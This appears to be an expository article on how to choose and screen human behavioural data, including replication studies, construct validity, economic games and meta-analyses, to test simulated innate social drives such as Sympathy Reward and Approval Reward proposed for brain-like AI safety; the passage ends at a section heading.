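# Choosing Human Data to Test Simulated Social Drives

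## Social drives in artificial agents and why they need human data

Some AI safety researchers want to build artificial agents that care about people for the same kind of reason that people care about each other. Humans seem to be born disposed to find some social events pleasant, such as a friend's laughter, and others painful, such as a friend's contempt. A programmer could in principle write something similar into an agent. Such an *innate social drive* is a part of the agent's reward function that makes some social events rewarding or aversive before any learning. Researchers can test a proposed drive in simulation long before anyone builds a powerful agent around it. To tell whether it works like the human one, they need records of what humans do, which vary a great deal in quality and in what they measure.

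### Reward functions and innate drives

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. At each time step the program, or agent, observes its surroundings and picks an action, and a reward function turns the result into a number. A chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move in between. Over many games the agent adjusts how it chooses actions to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward function determines what the agent learns to pursue, but the agent has to find the means, such as chess openings, itself.

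Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks the human brain follows this pattern. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) describes a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, and a "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Learning Subsystem starts from random settings and learns all its concepts within a lifetime. The Steering Subsystem contains genetically specified circuits that supply the brain's reward function, in which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. Byrnes guesses that there are dozens of such innate drives. His later post *Social drives 1* (2025) explains how a drive becomes a wish. When a reward arrives, whatever the person was just thinking about starts to seem good in itself, but only for as long as it keeps predicting reward. On this account, compassion and a sense of justice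 develop late, through learning from much cruder signals.

Byrnes gives several reasons for believing this in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). For example, if a programmer sets the reward function of the game-playing system MuZero to always return zero, the system acts at random forever and never develops concern for others. Biologists have also found small groups of hypothalamus cells in rodents that orchestrate aggression, and others that orchestrate parenting. Many psychologists disagree with the wider picture, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, whom Byrnes names among those who hold that evolution equipped the cortex itself with specialised modules. If they are right, a short reward function joined to a general learner leaves out part of what makes people social, and a simulated agent could fail to behave like a human even with a good drive.

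### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes proposes that much of human social life depends on a single circuit that becomes active when a person thinks about someone else. Its output depends on whether the other person registers as a friend or an enemy, and on whether they are thinking about the first person at the same moment. In the basic friendly case, which Byrnes calls *Sympathy Reward*, another's pleasure is rewarding and another's suffering is aversive. *Approval Reward* is the friendly case in which the other person's attention is on oneself, which makes their positive feelings about oneself rewarding. He writes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) that it is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. With enemies, the responses reverse, and their misery becomes pleasant. Byrnes would leave the hostile versions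 out of an artificial agent.

Sympathy Reward gives people a reason to relieve a friend's suffering, but also an equally good reason to stop noticing it. They can look away, decide that the sufferer is unimportant or an enemy, or convince themselves that the sufferer is fine. Byrnes asks why anyone keeps looking, and part of his answer is Approval Reward. People enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate people whom others admire. He also uses Approval Reward to explain why people who have just helped someone often feel better than they did before the trouble started, since Sympathy Reward alone would only return them to how they felt before.

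Byrnes aims to reverse-engineer these drives, ideally as readable pseudocode that fits human behaviour, makes evolutionary sense, and corresponds to something neurons could do. The pseudocode is meant for a future "brain-like" AI, which nobody has yet built and which would differ in kind from today's language models. Its developers would have to specify a reward function. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes treats the human drives as a starting point and warns against copying them wholesale, because they also come with bloodlust and status-seeking.

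He calls the two-part division of the brain rock-solid, but the particular social circuits "much more new and speculative". His biggest worry about the whole plan, according to *My AGI safety research* (2025), is that human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, inside a human society, with some balance of power. One of his aims for 2026, listed in the same post, is to work out which parts of the plan can be tested in advance. By July 2026 he still found the effects of Approval Reward hard to reason about, and the effects of the two drives together even harder, which is a fair argument for running simulations.

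To simulate a description such as "My friend seems to be feeling pleasure", we must also specify how the agent recognises a friend, what counts as a sign of pleasure, and how much reward follows. A *drive specification* is a proposal that states what triggers the drive and what reward results, precisely enough to program.

### A simulated drive

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, wrote down a specification close to Sympathy Reward and ran it. Each of their agents has an energy level that it must keep near a preferred value. A quantity D measures how far the agent has strayed from that value, and so works as a measure of distress. The reward is the fall in distress from one step to the next:

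rₜ₊₁ = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

where β is a scaling constant.

Their simplest environment imitates an experiment by the primatologist Frans de Waal, who separated two capuchin monkeys with a mesh, gave only one of them access to food, and found that it would share. In the simulation, one agent, the Possessor, has the food and at each step either eats it or passes it to the other agent, the Partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. It drops from High to Low with probability 0.1 per step, and only food restores it. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten consecutive steps.

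Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor. The first cares only about its own energy. It serves as a *null agent*, one with the same learning system and environment but without the drive under test. The second has what they call cognitive empathy: it can observe the Partner's energy, but its reward stays the same. The third has affective empathy. It cannot see the Partner's energy, but the Partner's distress enters its own:

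D = D(own) + w × D(partner), with w = 0.5

The fourth version has both.

The coupling gives the Possessor a reason to pass food. In this environment, D is about 0.05 when energy is High and 3.0 when it is Low. When the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low, passing the food cuts the Partner's distress by about 2.94, and half of that, 1.47, counts for the Possessor. The Possessor also runs a one-in-ten risk of dropping to Low itself, but that is an expected loss of only about 0.29, so passing is the better choice. With w at zero, only the loss remains, and the best policy is to eat at every step, whether or not the Possessor can see that the Partner is starving.

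As expected, over 20 training runs per version, the null agent and the agent with only cognitive empathy rarely kept the Partner going, while both coupled versions did. The Possessor with only affective empathy passed food constantly because it could not detect when the Partner needed it. The Possessor with both kinds of empathy learned to pass food mostly when the Partner was Low.

The two larger environments are the better test, because the first result follows almost directly from the arithmetic. In one, the Possessor must fetch food from the far end of a five-position track and carry it back to a trapped Partner. In the other, both agents roam a two-dimensional field, where a random accident can leave either one immobile until the other feeds it. Again, the agents helped only when they were coupled. This is a little surprising in the field, where even a self-interested agent might gain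 from keeping alive a companion that could later rescue it.

All this assumed that an agent can read its partner's internal state directly. Yoshida and Man then removed that assumption by giving both agents the same fixed rule for turning energy into an outward "expression", a list of five numbers. The Possessor learned a decoder that inferred its own energy from its own expressions, then applied it to the Partner's. On the track, coupled agents with a trained decoder kept both parties alive for an average of 2,100 to 2,800 steps, compared with roughly 350 for agents with cognitive empathy alone. But coupled agents with an untrained, random decoder still managed 1,100 to 1,600 steps. An agent can apparently help a fair amount while misreading its partner, so helping alone is weak evidence that it understands its partner.

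Yoshida and Man compared their agents only with one another. The monkeys inspired the layout of the first environment, but the analysis uses no data on how often or when monkeys share, and no human data. The experiments show that a coupled reward is enough to produce helping in these small environments, and that knowledge of a partner's need is not. They don't show whether monkeys or people help for this reason, or whether 0.5 is close to the right weight for a human. They also don't test some rival explanations. The Partner in the first two environments cannot repay a gift or show gratitude, so neither reciprocity nor anything like Approval Reward could operate. Byrnes expects Sympathy Reward to encourage looking away, which the Possessor cannot do.

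Aintelope, a volunteer project formed in 2022 in response to Byrnes's call for research, was an earlier attempt to simulate instincts. Its members collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and elsewhere, and hoped to show that a few could shape prosocial behaviour in groups of agents. *aintelope project update* (2024) describes a simulated savanna, work on agents with several instincts at once, and a first grant that paid two members from September 2023. It reports engineering progress but no comparison with human behaviour.

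### Why behaviour is hard to compare with a drive

The next step is to compare a simulated agent's behaviour or internal signals with *reference data*, which are findings from humans or apes. This is difficult because a drive specification describes only a drive, and nobody has ever observed a human drive on its own. An adult who hands money to a stranger in a laboratory is influenced by some innate disposition, but also by decades of praise and reprimand, their culture's views about generosity, and a guess about what the experimenter hopes to see. Byrnes makes the related point about AI that human social instincts have always operated in a human body and a human culture, and that the same drives may produce different behaviour elsewhere.

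Drives and behaviours do not correspond one to one. Sympathy Reward can lead one person to help and another to cross the street to avoid someone in distress, and helping can come from Sympathy Reward, Approval Reward, or an expectation of being repaid. An agent might therefore match human behaviour with the wrong drive, or have the right drive and fail to match because its simulated childhood was nothing like a human one. Sometimes the human measure and the agent's measure are about different things, a problem called construct mismatch. These problems affect every dataset, but some more than others. For example, culture has had less time to shape a six-month-old's behaviour than a university student's.

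### Three games and some statistical terms

Much of the human evidence comes from three games that economists have volunteers play for real money. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum. If the other accepts, both receive their shares, and if the other rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. In the *dictator game*, the first player decides the division and the second cannot reject it.

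In a *public goods game*, each member of a group gets an endowment and decides how much of it to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all members, whatever each put in. With four players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6, a player earns

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

Each token a player contributes lowers that player's earnings by 0.6 and raises the group's total earnings by 0.6. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns more by contributing nothing. Some versions add a stage in which players can pay to reduce one another's earnings.

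An *effect size* measures how large a difference is, not how certain we are that it exists. The most common, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their average. If d is 0.5, the average member of one group is half a standard deviation above the average member of the other. Cohen's d needs careful interpretation with simulated agents because copies of one program may hardly vary, and the same raw difference then produces a far larger d than it would among people.

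*Publication bias* arises because researchers and journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, so the average published effect tends to exceed the true one. A simulated drive fitted to that average will probably be too strong. *Preregistration* partly remedies this. Researchers file a dated plan of their hypothesis, sample and analysis before they see the data, which makes it harder to search for a pleasing result afterwards. In a *multi-laboratory replication*, many teams run the same procedure on their own participants and report every outcome. The pooled result gives a better estimate of the effect than a single study can, and the variation between laboratories shows how much the effect depends on the setting and the participants.

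## Deciding what a drive predicts before choosing a dataset

A researcher who builds a simulated agent and then looks for human data will probably find some that it fits. Drives have adjustable parameters, such as the weight w that Yoshida and Man put on a partner's distress, and changing one can bring an agent's rate of helping close to almost any rate seen in people. Roberts and Pashler, in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, argue that a close fit is poor evidence on its own. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data exclude those results, and whether any other outcome was likely beforehand. The first step is therefore to write down what the drive implies, and what would count against it, before choosing a dataset.

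### Explaining humans and designing an agent

The evidence that would count against a drive specification depends on the researcher's purpose. A scientist wants to show that the specification explains what humans do, while an engineer wants to show that an agent built with it behaves as its designers intend. Someone working on social drives for AI usually wants both, but the two purposes can require opposite data.

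Byrnes attributes spite to the same circuit as sympathy. If people enjoy watching a rival fail, a simulated circuit that never produces this enjoyment is a bad model of people, though an engineer building an artificial agent would be glad to leave it out. In July 2026, Byrnes suggested keeping the circuit's friend-or-enemy setting fixed at "friend" in such an agent. He expects to lose little by this, because an agent can oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims.

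Status-seeking is harder to remove. Byrnes would like to leave it out too, but he traces it to Approval Reward, which he wants to keep because it also makes people follow norms and take pride in being honest. An engineer who installs Approval Reward should therefore expect some status-seeking. Human data are useful as a warning of how much to expect, but the agent does better on the engineer's test if it seeks status less than people do.

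Human bodies, cultures and speed cause a different problem. Most human data come from people dealing with others of roughly equal power, who might catch them if they cheated. Byrnes worries that some good behaviour depends on that slim chance of getting caught, which a very capable agent might not face. He thinks motives without this weakness exist but don't arise automatically. Data from ordinary life are suitable for explaining humans, but they don't cover the situations that matter most to the engineer, which no human has ever been in.

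The main reason to trust a copied drive is its record in people, and each alteration weakens that reason. The human comparison is therefore useful even to someone interested only in safety. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an AI's motivations need not resemble human ones, as long as together they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs the AI actually meets. But Byrnes suspects that removing a major emotion could disturb sympathy, which in his model relies on briefly simulating what another person feels. It seems safest to compare the whole circuit with human data first, including its hostile parts, then remove the unwanted parts and test the altered agent against the design requirements.

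### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests, since nobody can observe a trait such as anxiety directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such a postulated attribute a *construct* and asked how to show that a test measures it.

Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) Test X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Suppose that X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense someone is, and at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt a person's thinking, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Of the two, only anxiety explains the whole pattern. Cronbach and Meehl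 give more weight to successful predictions about very different kinds of behaviour, because a rival explanation is unlikely to account for them all.

They also point out that researchers validate an inference drawn from a test, not the test itself. Records of people helping might be excellent evidence about how often people help but very weak evidence for Sympathy Reward.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a procedure. They ask for *convergent* evidence that different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and *discriminant* evidence that measures of different traits do not agree too closely. Both are necessary because every score reflects the method as well as the trait. To separate these influences, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates all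 the results.

One of their examples is a 1937 study by Anderson that measured hunger and thirst in laboratory animals using an obstruction box, where an animal must cross a barrier to reach a goal, and an activity wheel, which records running. Hunger in the box correlated with hunger on the wheel at only 0.48, while hunger and thirst on the wheel correlated at 0.87. Repeated measurements on the wheel correlated at 0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst, so random error alone would limit the correlation between the two drives to about √(0.83 × 0.92) = 0.87. The observed correlation reached that limit, so the wheel gave no evidence that hunger and thirst were different.

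Social traits did no better in a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but rated honesty correlated at just 0.12 with honesty scored from a word-association test. A simulated honesty drive fitted to those ratings would mostly have matched the children's general opinion of one another. Campbell and Fiske found that, in the studies they collected, the way a trait was measured usually affected scores more than the trait itself did. Results from two economic games may likewise agree largely because both involve playing for small sums in a laboratory.

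Failed predictions are also hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl list three possibilities: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was a bad test of it. *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues) gives the example of testing whether coffee makes people alert by having them play a game. If coffee makes the players jittery and they do worse, many people would blame the game and keep the theory. In a simulation, the learning algorithm or the agent's artificial upbringing might also have caused the failure.

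Cronbach and Meehl allow a researcher to repair a theory after it fails, but they require fresh data to test the repaired version. The same should apply to a drive. A dataset used to adjust w can no longer test w, so the researcher needs a *held-out test*, a dataset not used to build or tune the drive.

### Three kinds of construct mismatch

Sometimes the human measure does not capture the drive. Cronbach and Meehl describe tests of "empathy" that scored judges on how well they predicted a person's questionnaire answers after observing that person briefly. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how judges tended to see people in general, so a high score was not evidence of skill at reading a particular person. Even a perfect score would have shown understanding, not concern, and Yoshida and Man's agent with only cognitive empathy had understanding without concern.

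Sometimes the agent's test and the human study measure different things. A person judges hunger from a face, a voice and what they know about someone's day, and can usually walk away. In Yoshida and Man's basic task, an agent with cognitive empathy reads its partner's exact energy level and cannot leave, so a matching rate of sharing would be a coincidence. Scoring can cause the same problem. How long both agents survive depends on whether enough food is passed between them, and is weak evidence of whether the giver responded to need.

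Even if both measures are sound, learning or culture may produce the result without the drive. Parents praise children for sharing, and a child who cared only about getting sweets and avoiding scoldings could learn to share. Beren Millidge went further in 2023, suggesting that empathy is a natural by-product of how brains learn to predict reward, so evolution did not need to build it for its social benefits. Roughly, someone else's pain resembles one's own, so the learned response to one carries over to the other. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that the two situations are not very similar, and that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things. A person can like feta and dislike tofu, for example. He also expects a learner to lose the carried-over feeling once it notices that another's injury never hurts it.

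### What a null agent has to share with the real one

The most direct way to check whether learning alone could have produced a result is to run a null agent. If it matches the human data as well as the agent with the drive does, the match is not evidence about the drive. A fair comparison gives both agents the same senses, learning algorithm, surroundings and length of training. Length matters particularly for the dispute between Millidge and Byrnes. Some empathy might appear early in a null agent and then fade, as Byrnes would expect, and a short run would miss the fading.

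A null agent can also help for selfish reasons. In an earlier paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man found that their null agent did not share, and they inferred that sharing requires some further motive. That inference is fair for their task, in which the partner cannot repay a gift. Where partners can repay, a selfish agent might learn to share, so researchers need to rerun the null agent in each new environment.

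Another useful control is an agent whose drive works but responds to the wrong things, like Yoshida and Man's coupled agents with an untrained decoder. Without those agents, a researcher might have attributed the whole benefit of coupling to reading the partner correctly.

### Questions to ask of a dataset

With the predictions written down, a researcher can ask the same five questions of each candidate dataset.

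- How close does the behaviour lie to the innate drive? Wincing at a stranger's injury probably involves less learning than leaving money to a hospital, so it says more about the drive.
- How reliable is the finding? Noise limits how well anything can match it. Anderson's hunger scores from the obstruction box agreed with themselves at only 0.58, so even a perfect measure of hunger could not be expected to correlate with them above √0.58, or about 0.76.
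- Can an agent take the same test? It needs the same options and information as the people had, including the option to leave if they had it. An agent without language cannot fill in a questionnaire about its feelings.
- Do rival drives imply different results? A famous, thoroughly replicated finding is no use for choosing between Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward if both imply it.
- Whom does it sample? *Social drives 1* expects people to differ in the strength of their Sympathy Reward, so a group average may describe none of its members. A sample from a single university also mixes the drive with a single culture.

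More observations of the same situation may not help with the question about rival drives. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, show this for a simple model in which an agent's total reward is

own reward + λ × average reward of the others

Here λ is the agent's altruism. At 1 it values others' welfare as much as its own, at 0 it ignores them, and at −1 it wants to harm them as much as it wants to benefit itself. An observer who sees only the agents' behaviour has to infer both λ and each agent's own rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that watching one fixed group leaves those rewards ambiguous, even if the observer already knows λ. Watching each agent in two groups can determine those rewards up to a constant, if its companions behave differently enough. If estimates confuse an agent's own rewards with its altruism,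 using them to build altruistic agents could produce hostile ones.

Their model assumes that agents know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everybody. Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting contradicts the second assumption, so the proof does not directly apply to his drives. The proof is still a reason to prefer datasets that record the same people with different partners or under different conditions.

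### A worked prediction table

In a hypothetical test, an agent can press a lever to send food to a neighbour, but doing so leaves the agent worse off. The neighbour cannot return the favour, and the agent cannot leave. In some trials the neighbour looks hungry. In others a screen hides the neighbour, and the agent thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the neighbour is hungry. Sometimes a watcher shows pleasure whenever the agent sends food. When there is no watcher, the neighbour doesn't find out who sent the food either, because a grateful neighbour would also be an audience. The agent regards everyone as a friend.

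Suppose that the agent presses the lever if

w × p × d + a × v > c

where p is the probability that the neighbour is hungry, d is the relief that food would bring, w is the weight the agent gives to that relief, a is the value of a watcher's approval, v is 1 with a watcher and 0 without, and c is the cost. For illustration, let d be 4 and c be 1. The Sympathy Reward agent has w = 0.5 and a = 0, the Approval Reward agent has w = 0 and a = 2, and the null agent has zero for both. The table gives each agent's net gain from pressing.

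| Agent | Need visible, observed | Need visible, unobserved | Need hidden, observed | Need hidden, unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | Helps (+1.0) | Helps (+1.0) | Does not help (−0.8) | Does not help (−0.8) |
| Approval Reward | Helps (+1.0) | Does not help (−1.0) | Helps (+1.0) | Does not help (−1.0) |
| Null agent | Does not help (−1.0) | Does not help (−1.0) | Does not help (−1.0) | Does not help (−1.0) |
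| What the condition separates | Either drive from the null agent | Sympathy Reward from Approval Reward and the null agent | Approval Reward from Sympathy Reward and the null agent | Nothing |

The obvious experiment, in which people watch someone respond to visible distress, cannot distinguish Sympathy Reward from Approval Reward. To identify all three agents, it is enough to test them with visible need and no watcher, and with hidden need and a watcher. Testing them with hidden need and no watcher only shows how often an agent presses the lever by accident. A failure to help in that condition is not evidence of weak sympathy because, as *Social drives 1* notes, Alice won't help Bob if she doesn't know he is suffering, however much she cares.

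This pattern also answers Roberts and Pashler's objection. A researcher can adjust w to match one rate of helping, but no value of w makes the pure Sympathy Reward agent respond to a watcher, and no value of a makes the pure Approval Reward agent respond to need.

People presumably have both drives. An agent with w = 0.5 and a = 2 helps in every condition except hidden need without a watcher. When the need is visible, it helps with or without an audience, so a researcher who recorded only whether it helped would conclude that approval made no difference. But if the cost rises to 2.5, it helps with visible need only when someone is watching, and an agent with either drive alone doesn't help at all. Data on how much people will give up to help are therefore more useful than a count of how many helped.

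Small changes to the specification change the predictions in the table. If the agent behind the screen thought its partner was probably hungry, Sympathy Reward would make it press the lever without seeing the partner. Yoshida and Man's agent with affective empathy alone also gave without seeing its partner, because its reward depended on the partner's actual energy and it learned in training that giving this way increased its reward. It would not have learned this if its reward had depended only on visible signs of distress, so a drive specification has to state whether the reward depends on the partner's actual state or on visible signs of it.

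Approval Reward has a similar complication because, in Byrnes's account, a thought can be rewarding by itself, as when someone realises that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment. A person might therefore help in private because they enjoy imagining how others would admire them. Byrnes considers imagined approval much weaker than real approval. If it were worth 0.6 in the example, the Approval Reward agent would still not help in private at a cost of 1, but it would at a cost of 0.5. Since Approval Reward can therefore explain private helping when the cost is trivial, experiments on being observed need a cost high enough that imagined approval would not outweigh it.

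Letting the agent leave changes the prediction for Sympathy Reward, since leaving is another way to escape the discomfort. A low rate of helping would no longer be evidence against the drive. The researcher would also have to record departures and check whether the agent leaves more often when the neighbour looks hungry, which the null agent would not be expected to do.

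## Checking whether an adult social effect replicates

To separate Sympathy Reward from Approval Reward, a researcher needs to know how much an audience changes human giving. Several famous findings about adult generosity and honesty have replicated poorly, including one about pictures of eyes. In 2006, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts hung a picture above the honesty box where colleagues paid for drinks in a university coffee room, alternating each week between eyes and flowers. People paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes. A designer who built an agent whose approval-seeking responds to anything resembling a face would be relying on a conclusion about humans that most later experiments don't support.

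### How often published effects hold up

Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals in 2016, and 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. In both projects, about 60% of the replications found a statistically significant effect in the original direction (11 of 18 and 13 of 21). The effects averaged about two-thirds of their original size in the economics project and about half in the social science project.

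The larger SCORE project, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, drew on 54 journals. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers replicated by the same standard. The rate was 49% in psychology and 42.5% in economics, though the economics figure comes from only 24 papers. Other definitions of success gave overall rates from 29% to 75%, so a single replication rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

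For simulations, the drop in effect size is more useful than the success rate. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. With two groups of equal size, those correlations correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.52 and 0.20. A drive tuned to the typical published effect would therefore be more than twice as strong as the replications justify. The overall drop combines real effects that are somewhat smaller than reported with effects that may not exist, so halving every published effect is not a good remedy.

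### A screening procedure

A researcher can screen an adult finding in five steps.

1. Find the original study. Note who took part, exactly which groups the authors compared, and the effect with its 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of values compatible with the data.
2. Look for preregistered replications, starting with multi-laboratory ones. Public databases help but have gaps. For example, FORRT's *Nobody's watching?* entry, on an early experiment with pictures of eyes, lists only one replication. It is worth searching the papers that cite the original too.
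3. Look for meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and prefer those that correct for publication bias. Check how they handled participants who ignored the instructions.
4. Check whether a journal has retracted or corrected the original, or any study that a meta-analysis depends on.
5. Take the target value from the least biased estimate. This is usually a multi-laboratory result that keeps everyone in the group to which chance assigned them. The next best is a single large preregistered study, then a bias-corrected meta-analysis. The original study comes last.

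### Time pressure and cooperation

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that people contribute more in a public goods game when they have to decide quickly. They told some players to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. Rand's explanation was that people learn from daily life that cooperating usually benefits them, and apply the habit in the laboratory before noticing that it doesn't benefit them there. Even if the effect replicates, it would therefore give a designer only weak evidence that cooperation comes from a fast innate drive that slower planning overrules.

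In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated one of the experiments in 21 laboratories across 12 countries, with 3,596 participants. Rand supplied the original materials and advised on the protocol. Hurried players contributed 0.37 percentage points less of their money than delayed players, with a confidence interval from −2.60 to 1.86. In the original data, the same calculation shows hurried players contributing 8.6 points more, with an interval from −1.84 to 19.00.

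The original analysis included only the players who kept to the time limits and found a difference of 15.31 points. Bouwmeester and colleagues got 10.37 points when they did the same, but this doesn't show that the effect replicated. Only 34.1% of their hurried players answered in time, while 92.5% of the delayed players waited long enough. Suppose that half of all people decide quickly and contribute 60% of their money, the other half decide slowly and contribute 40%, and time pressure changes nobody's contribution. The delayed group averages 50%. If only the quick deciders answer in time and the researcher drops the rest, the hurried group averages 60%, and the 10-point difference comes entirely from dropping the slow deciders.

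Small samples make such errors worse. The standard error of the original estimate was about (19.00 + 1.84) / (2 × 1.96), or 5.3 points. With that standard error, a difference must exceed about 1.96 × 5.3, or 10.4 points, to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 2 points, any significant result in the right direction would exaggerate it at least fivefold.

Pooling studies does not always settle whether an effect replicates. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), Rand combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants, concluded that intuition favours cooperation, and found no sign of publication bias in three statistical tests. But his main estimate left out people who had not followed the instructions, and tests for publication bias cannot detect a flaw within the studies. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) included those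 people. It found an average effect of 2.19 points across 82 experiments and 29,315 participants, but this depended entirely on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion over reason. Without those six, there was no discernible effect. People given that instruction may have guessed that the experimenter wanted them to be generous.

### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin is a hormone that also carries signals in the brain, so a designer might take a link between oxytocin and trust as evidence of where a social drive is located. The evidence for this link comes from the *trust game*, in which an investor decides how much money to send to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to return. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave 58 male investors a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo. The oxytocin group sent 17% more on average, and 45%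 of them sent the maximum, compared with 21% of the placebo group.

Later studies gave mixed results, and many were small or changed the procedure. *Oxytocin and Trust*, by Declerck, Boone and colleagues, discusses a much larger replication that they published in 2020 with Ernst Fehr, one of the original authors. They restored the minimal social contact between investors and trustees that an earlier replication had left out, and oxytocin still had no effect. In a second condition without contact, they saw signs that oxytocin might increase trust among men who were not very trusting to begin with. They had not predicted this and said it needed confirmation.

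Kroll and colleagues also found no effect, both in a new sample of 211 people and after adding 321 from the 2020 study. With the pooled data, they could rule out all but very small effects. They saw no sign that a person's usual level of trust made a difference.

In August 2026, however, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues reported a preregistered test of the idea from the 2020 data in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*. They recruited 359 men with low trust scores, who played in complete anonymity. The men who received oxytocin sent about 15% more. Adding an earlier sample of 219 raised the estimate to 16.9%, but that sample appears to come from the study that first suggested the idea, so 15% is the less biased figure.

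This is good evidence for a narrow effect, but an independent team still needs to replicate it, and Kroll's results are a reason for caution. Even if it replicates, the effect would be a poor target for a simulated drive. According to University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, Fehr thinks the hormone may make people expect more cooperation or fear being cheated less. Neither would mean that an investor finds the other player's pleasure or approval rewarding.

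### Pictures of eyes and real observers

Other researchers soon questioned the coffee-room study. *Cues-of-Being-Watched Paradigm Revisited* describes a reanalysis and an attempted replication that did not clearly support it. In 2017, Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses of experiments on artificial cues of surveillance, mostly pictures of eyes. One covered how much people gave, in 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, and the other covered whether they gave anything, in 27 experiments with nearly 20,000. Neither found a reliable increase in generosity, and the British Psychological Society gives the effect sizes as 0.03 and 0.13 respectively. In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, Rotella, Sparks and colleagues then tested whether the pictures worked only on certain kinds of people, and again found no effect.

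Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, replies that the meta-analysis of generosity left out studies like his own. He suspects that the effect is fragile in economic games but may be real in some everyday settings, and asks for replications with the right conditions. Pollet, in *No Support for the Watching Eyes Effect*, reports three experiments in an everyday setting. Researchers dropped 540 letters around Dutch neighbourhoods, some with eyes printed on the envelope, and the eyes did not significantly change how many letters people returned. But *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* pools 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and reports that eye images reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%. That result is not a suitable target for Approval Reward, because not stealing is different from giving and fear of punishment could explain the reduction.

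Real observation has better support. In 2018, Alex Bradley, Claire Lawrence and Eamonn Ferguson pooled 134 results from 117 papers and found a correlation of 0.14 between being observable and acting generously or cooperatively, equivalent to a d of about 0.28. The effect was larger when people were actually watching than when participants only felt watched. This is a meta-analysis, not a preregistered multi-laboratory test, so the true effect may well be smaller.

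The contrast between real people and pictures is consistent with Approval Reward, which depends on what another person feels. A null agent that has learned generous people get repaid could show the same contrast, so the simulated watchers should be unable to repay anyone.

### Moral licensing

*Moral licensing* is the idea that people feel free to behave worse after doing something good. In an early experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller (2001) gave some participants a chance to reject sexist statements. Those participants were then more willing to say that a job suited a man better than a woman. An agent with Approval Reward might do something similar if extra approval mattered less to it once it had plenty.

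Irene Blanken and colleagues pooled the literature in 2015 and found a moderate effect, with a d of 0.31. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which is a typical sign of publication bias. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott used two methods to correct for this in 2019. One plots each study's effect against its standard error and extrapolates to a standard error of zero, which gave a d of −0.05. The other estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published and adjusts the average accordingly, which gave 0.18. The methods rely on different assumptions, and nobody knows which fits this literature better, so a researcher should treat any value from about zero to 0.18 as possible.

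Averaging may also hide useful differences between conditions. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Amanda Rotella and colleagues found a much larger licensing effect when someone had observed the first good deed than when no one had. If preregistered experiments confirm that difference, it could be a good test of Approval Reward, because Sympathy Reward alone would not predict it.

### Reminders and signatures as aids to honesty

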